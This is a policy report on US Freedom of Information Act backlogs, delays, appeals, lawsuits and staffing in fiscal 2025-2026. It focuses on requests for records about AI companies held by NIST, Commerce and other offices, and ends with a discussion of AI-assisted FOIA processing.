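In fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, 2025, federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests and processed 1,635,055, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Both numbers were records. The backlog also reached a record 339,671, up 27% from the previous year. It has grown by 195% since 2016, when Congress last amended the law, according to *It's time for Congress to reform FOIA* (2026) by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

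Simple requests took an average of 49 working days, up from 23 a decade earlier. The summary has no average for complex requests, which typically involve many records or several offices. Agencies finished three quarters of those within 100 working days, but 2.3% took more than 400.

Agencies released everything requested in only 9.5% of the requests they processed, partly because they closed about half of all requests without applying any exemption, most often because they found no records. When they did review records for exemptions, they released everything in 18.9% of cases, part in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. The Reporters Committee combines the last two figures to report that agencies denied more than 81% of these requests in part or in full. That is accurate, but it includes both files with one redacted phone number and files withheld completely. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's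 *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* reports that full grants fell from 38% in 2010 to 12% in fiscal 2024.

Requesters filed 32,059 administrative appeals in fiscal 2025, 59% more than the year before. Agencies decided 23,108, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled, from 5,382 to 11,652. Agencies took an average of 94 working days to decide an appeal, although the law allows 20. The summary does not include the number of appeals that succeeded.

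The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, found that full-time FOIA staff at 15 Cabinet departments and 10 independent agencies fell by 16% in a year, while backlogs there rose by 27% (*The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

These totals are a poor guide to how long someone will wait for records about an AI company. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, many from people who wanted their own immigration files. Privacy exemptions made up 61% of the exemptions agencies cited, and Exemption 4 made up less than 1%. At NIST, by contrast, Exemptions 3 and 4 accounted for 24 of the 45 exemptions cited in fiscal 2024, according to the Department of Commerce's *DOC FOIA Annual Report*.

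### The offices that hold AI records

The General Services Administration, whose staff wrote the leaked report on Grok, lost a third of its FOIA staff in fiscal 2025, and its backlog rose from 354 to 945 requests. The Commerce Department lost 26% of its staff, and its backlog rose by 40%.

The table compares more recent figures for the Department of Commerce's separate offices, from its *Fiscal Year 2025 Quarter 2* and *Fiscal Year 2026 Quarter 3*. The last column is each office's backlog divided by the number of requests it processed that quarter.

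| Office | Quarter | Received | Processed | Backlogged | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | January to March 2025 | 88 | 75 | 232 | 9 months |
| NIST | April to June 2026 | 49 | 35 | 275 | 2 years |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | January to March 2025 | 66 | 127 | 143 | 3 months |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | April to June 2026 | 86 | 71 | 180 | 8 months |
| Immediate Office of the Secretary | January to March 2025 | 147 | 167 | 561 | 10 months |
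| Immediate Office of the Secretary | April to June 2026 | 26 | 35 | 601 | More than 4 years |

For NIST in 2026, the calculation is 275 ÷ 35, or about 7.9 quarters (nearly two years). This roughly estimates how long a new request would wait if NIST kept working at that pace, answered requests strictly in order and found each one equally hard. None of these assumptions is quite right. One quarter may be unusual, and requesters withdraw some requests. The backlog also leaves out requests that are not yet overdue, so the true queue is a little longer. Most importantly, agencies put simple requests in a faster queue, so a request for one short document could take weeks, while a search of officials' emails could take much longer than two years.

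NIST's record in fiscal 2024 suggests that a difficult request could realistically take two years. Half of its simple requests took 16.5 working days or less, but these include many that NIST closed quickly without releasing anything. When it released information, the median was 63.5 working days for a simple request and 273.5 (about 13 months) for a complex one. The backlog has grown since then. NIST had no full-time FOIA employees that year, only part-time work equal to 3.25 full-time positions. It also held the Commerce Department's oldest unanswered request, from August 2012.

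Asking for expedited processing is unlikely to help much. In fiscal 2024, NIST granted one of the nine such requests it decided, and the Bureau of Industry and Security granted one of 21. The two expedited requests that NIST finished that year took 109 and 163 working days, far longer than its median for complex requests that were not expedited.

The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* for April to June 2026 lists 144 backlogged requests, 110 processed and 13 received. The headings are probably right, although the columns are in the reverse of the usual order and someone may have entered the numbers under the wrong ones. In mid-August the office gave Protect Democracy's request the number 26-F-142, which suggests that it had received about 142 requests since the previous October, so it could hardly have received 144 in one quarter. If the headings are right, the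 office processed requests fast enough to clear its backlog in about four months at that pace. This was unusually fast for an office that blamed limited resources for its delay in answering Protect Democracy.

OMB received one of Public Citizen's requests about Grok. NOTUS reports that OMB told another group, the Center for Biological Diversity, that it would need three to five years to supply one political appointee's calendar. Brett Hartl, the center's government affairs director, believes OMB was deliberately slow because the calendar might be sensitive. The estimate alone does not prove this, but a calendar is among the easier records to find.

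### What a late answer is worth

If NIST takes two years to release its evaluation of a model, the company may no longer sell that model. The evaluation could still show whether the government noticed a problem and how it responded, but it would no longer help a customer decide whether to use the model.

Delayed records can arrive too late to inform a purchase or a vote. GSA's agreement to sell Grok to federal agencies runs until March 2027, so a slow response to a request about Grok's safety review could arrive after the agreement ends. In the European Union, a group that asked in April 2023 for correspondence about the AI Act was still in dispute with the Commission when the Act became law.

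Delay occasionally helps a requester, because claims of commercial harm weaken once a model is obsolete, and because Exemption 7(A) lapses when a case ends. Journalists usually can't wait that long, though a historian can. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who litigates requests for news organizations, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with deadlines as long as a book's.

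Requesters without lawyers are the most likely to give up. According to FOIA Advisor, requesters withdrew 1,508 of the 3,916 requests that the Education Department counted as processed in fiscal 2025, or about 39%. The rate across the government was less than 2%. Some requesters may have found what they needed elsewhere, and an agency can also record a withdrawal when a requester doesn't answer a letter.

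Fees can also end a request. In fiscal 2024, NIST denied 50 of the 56 fee waiver requests it decided and closed 19 records requests for fee-related reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security granted 57 of 66 fee waiver requests and closed no records requests over fees, so a requester seeking records that both offices hold may do better to start with the Bureau.

### Letters that close old requests

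Some agencies write to ask people who have waited a long time whether they are "still interested", and close the request if nobody replies. POGO's *Energy’s “Still Interested” Policy Violates Open Records Law* describes how agencies adopted the practice to reduce backlogs, sometimes giving as little as a week's notice. A requester who had moved or changed email addresses could lose a request without knowing it. The Justice Department later issued guidance that limits the use of these letters and calls for giving requesters at least 30 working days to reply.

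On August 14, 2025, the Energy Department went much further, publishing a Federal Register notice that it would close every request its headquarters had received before October 1, 2024, unless the requester emailed within about a month. The Department of Energy (2025) explained that incoming requests had more than tripled in four years, to over 4,000. Northey (2025) reported in *‘Still interested’?* that the department also complained of "vexatious requesters and automated bots". But closing requests by age does not single out bots, and it falls hardest on the people whom the department has kept waiting longest, including those who never see the Federal Register.

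American Oversight sued, and on August 5, 2026, a federal judge in Washington struck the policy down. American Oversight (2026) reports that the judge found no authority in FOIA for making requesters reaffirm their interest because an agency is late. After the case began, the department promised to keep processing the group's own requests, but the judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit on that basis. The U.S. Agency for International Development had announced a nearly identical policy in September 2025. After the ruling, American Oversight demanded that the agency restore any requests it had closed (American Oversight, 2026).

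The ruling concerned a blanket policy, so agencies may still argue that they can send individual letters. MuckRock (2026) reports that agencies have sent more of these letters over the past decade and often close cases within days when nobody responds.

A related kind of letter tells the requester to narrow the request or have it closed. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) reports that the Energy Department sends these letters most often. The department once found 92,823 pages that might match a request about greenhouse gas reports. It gave the Archive three business days to narrow the request to fewer than 5,000 pages and wrote that it would otherwise treat the request as "voluntarily withdrawn".

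A broad request about AI, such as Alliance Defending Freedom's request to NIST for documents that mention "bias", could easily produce a similar result. Anyone who files a request that broad should check email often and have a narrower version ready.

### Appealing or suing

An appeal costs nothing and does not require a lawyer, but at the Commerce Department it has been close to useless for getting records quickly. The department's Information Law Division handles appeals against NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security. In fiscal 2024 it decided 21 appeals and ended the year with 252 overdue, which would take 12 years to clear at that rate. The median appeal took 388 working days, or about a year and a half, and the oldest one pending dated from November 2012.

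Few appeals succeeded. The division upheld the original decision in 12 of the 21 appeals, partly reversed it or sent it back in one, and closed the other eight for other reasons. Across the department, two of 41 appeals succeeded completely and five in part. These numbers are small, and the government-wide summary does not allow a comparison of success rates.

Other agencies decide appeals faster. In fiscal 2025, appeals took an average of 69 working days at the Justice Department and 44 at Homeland Security, but 195, or more than nine months, at the Defense Department.

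A requester can sue once the deadline for deciding an appeal has passed, so Commerce's long wait is a much bigger problem for people who can't afford a lawsuit. For those who can, the best course after a refusal is usually to appeal promptly, include any evidence that the search missed records, and sue if the deadline passes without a decision.

FOIA lawsuits are increasing. NOTUS searched federal court dockets and found more than 1,000 in the first 15 months of President Trump's second term, compared with 591 in the same part of President Biden's term. Many requesters sued only because an agency had not responded. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) identifies missed deadlines as the leading cause of FOIA litigation.

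A lawsuit often gets an agency to respond sooner, as the Energy Department's promise to American Oversight shows. Protect Democracy received a list of withheld records within two months of suing, and The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's AI agreements. But a faster answer may still be a refusal, and disputes over exemptions are slow. The Washington Post waited almost 23 months for a partial ruling on Tesla's crash data.

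Suing costs about $400 in filing fees, and a lawyer's time can cost far more. A successful requester may recover legal fees, but only at the end. Agencies spent $50.7 million on FOIA litigation in fiscal 2025, almost 8% of their total FOIA costs. A small office that has to meet a judge's timetable for one requester also has less time for everyone else in the queue.

Mediation by OGIS is free. The office handled 6,061 requests for help in fiscal 2025 and closed 99% of its cases within 90 days, although a closed case does not mean the requester received records. Only 35 of its cases involved Commerce. Mediation is most useful for finding out where a request stands or agreeing to narrow it. It is least useful when a company and an agency both want to keep a record secret.

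### Why agencies fall behind

Agencies have a strong case that their work has outgrown their staff. Between fiscal 2015 and 2025, annual requests rose from 713,168 to 1,707,197, while full-time FOIA staff grew only from about 4,120 to 4,820. New requests per staff member rose from about 173 to about 354. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Restoring Judicial Review Under the Freedom of Information Act* describes FOIA offices as understaffed and underfunded even before the recent cuts.

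A subcommittee of the FOIA Advisory Committee, a federal body that includes officials and requesters, surveyed 193 current and recent FOIA staff between January and March 2026. According to its *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), two thirds were moderately or extremely concerned about the volume of requests. Respondents named emails as the hardest records to process and complained of requests for "any and all" records on a subject. One wrote that their agency now warns every requester to expect a 12-month wait.

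Automated requests are part of the problem. In the survey, 46% of respondents had received requests they believed AI had generated, and one described 100 arriving within seconds. But 58% of that group thought such requests made up no more than a tenth of the total. Most were also guessing from odd wording, repeated errors or speed, and ordinary software has been able to produce form letters for decades.

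In March 2026 the Justice Department partly blamed slow responses on a "small group of prolific requestors and litigants", according to Howard (2026) in *The Department of Justice celebrated the FOIA*. Howard blames staff cuts instead. There is some truth in the department's complaint. Employees of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sent agencies thousands of requests during the Biden administration. One of them, Roman Jankowski, now runs FOIA at Homeland Security, NOTUS reports.

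NIST, however, received 44% fewer requests in the spring of 2026 than in early 2025. Its backlog still grew, because the number it processed fell by 53%. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 probably added to the backlog, but it ended months before the spring quarter began. Staff losses are a more likely explanation for the slow pace, though the figures for Commerce's staff do not show how many people left NIST's own FOIA work. Other agencies have told judges in at least 26 cases that staff cuts had reduced their ability to answer requests, according to Washington Post reporting that NOTUS cites.

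### Narrower requests

Requesters can shorten their own wait by asking for less, and the FBI has supplied unusually exact figures on how much this helps. Farnsworth (2026), in *Three Years For 250 Pages*, reports what the bureau told the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors less immigration:

| Size of request | Average time at the FBI |
|---|---|
| About 50 pages | 8 months |
| About 250 pages | 36 months |
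| About 500 pages | 44 months |
| The largest requests | 79 months |

Requesters save the most time by getting into the fastest queue. Cutting a request from 250 pages to 50 saves 28 months, while cutting it from 500 to 250 saves eight. Many of the most useful records about AI companies are short enough for the fastest queue. The White House framework for reviewing models, for example, is seven pages long, and a testing agreement may not be much longer. Eight months is still a long time to wait for 50 pages, and an appeals court in Washington has held that agencies should generally release records within "days or a few weeks" of deciding to do so.

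Narrowing a request has limits. The FBI's processing times do not apply to other agencies, and its fastest queue would slow down if everyone used it. Splitting a large request into many small ones may not work, because agencies can combine related requests from the same person, as NIST did when it closed 33 requests in fiscal 2024. A narrow request also returns only what the requester already knows to ask for. The request that exposed Clearview AI succeeded because it covered suppliers it did not name.

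### Publication without a request

Agencies must post online any records they have released that people have requested three or more times. FOIA offices posted about 4.2 million records in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, but the Environmental Protection Agency alone posted 77% of them. NIST reported posting none under these rules in fiscal 2024. If three people separately requested NIST's agreements with AI developers and NIST released them, it would have to post them online.

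The FOIA Advisory Committee wants Congress to require agencies to publish their request logs at least every quarter, with fields for the subject, the result, the exemptions cited and the closing date. The National Archives' *2024-2026 FOIA Advisory Committee Approves Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) records the committee's July 2026 vote for this and ten other proposals. Publishing a log takes little work because agencies already track this information. It would let a requester see whether anyone had obtained a CAISI evaluation and copy the wording of a successful request. The FTC's log similarly helped show how the agency handled requests about ChatGPT.

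Publishing logs would not release any company's test results, and agencies still have to review sensitive records before posting them. Proactive disclosure saves the most work when an agency writes a document for publication from the start, as CAISI did with its report on Kimi K3.

### Staff and money

The OGIS figures provide some evidence that hiring reduces backlogs. The Small Business Administration increased its FOIA staff by 51% in fiscal 2025 and cut its backlog by 73%, and the National Science Foundation had similar results. But the Treasury lost 39% of its staff and its backlog barely changed, while the Defense Department kept nearly all of its staff and its backlog rose by 42%. These results also depend on how difficult the requests are, what technology is available and how many requests an agency closes without a search.

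Restoring staff at NIST would reduce its backlog slowly. If the agency returned to processing 75 requests a quarter while 49 arrived, its backlog of 275 would shrink by 26 a quarter and take more than two and a half years to clear. If it kept processing 35, the backlog would grow by 14 a quarter. NIST spent about $471,000 on FOIA in fiscal 2024, so even doubling that budget would cost the government very little.

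The committee asked Congress to require agencies to fund FOIA work well enough to answer requests on time. It also proposed a specialized FOIA court, which could resolve disputes faster than general courts if it had enough judges. The court would help less when requests are still unread, unless agencies also had the staff to obey its orders.

### AI-assisted processing

In a survey that OGIS helped conduct in early 2025, 18.6% of agencies reported using AI or machine learning to process FOIA requests. These tools can find relevant records that a keyword search would miss and suggest redactions for staff to check, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency*. Agencies probably need the most help with searching. The University of Maryland College of Information's *The Case For Applying AI to FOIA Processing* warns that larger agencies will have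 to search archives of tens to hundreds of millions of emails.

Marshall proposes judging each use of AI in two steps. The first is to assess how likely it is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be. Acknowledging requests, answering questions about their status and removing duplicate documents are low-risk because AI does these tasks fairly well and mistakes matter little. Decisions at the core of FOIA are high-risk. The second step is to test whether the tool gets more nonexempt information to the public, and faster. Marshall also wants the Office of Management and Budget to add FOIA processing to the uses of AI that it presumes to be high-impact, which require extra precautions.

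This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it is harder to decide whether a tool should do the searching. Requesters can see when a tool has redacted too much and appeal, but they may never find out that it missed an important email. An agency should therefore test a search tool on old requests that staff have already answered by hand, and count what the tool missed as well as the time it saved.

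Records about AI companies raise two further difficulties. Exemption 4 depends on facts outside the document, such as whether a company actually keeps the information private and whether the agency promised confidentiality. A model given only the document would lack these facts and might redact anything that looks technical. An agency could also use a developer's own model to decide what the public may read about that developer. Staff could avoid this by using a different company's model or by reviewing those records themselves. At NIST, which received only 49 requests in one quarter, staff could have AI sort the documents and still make every exemption decision themselves.
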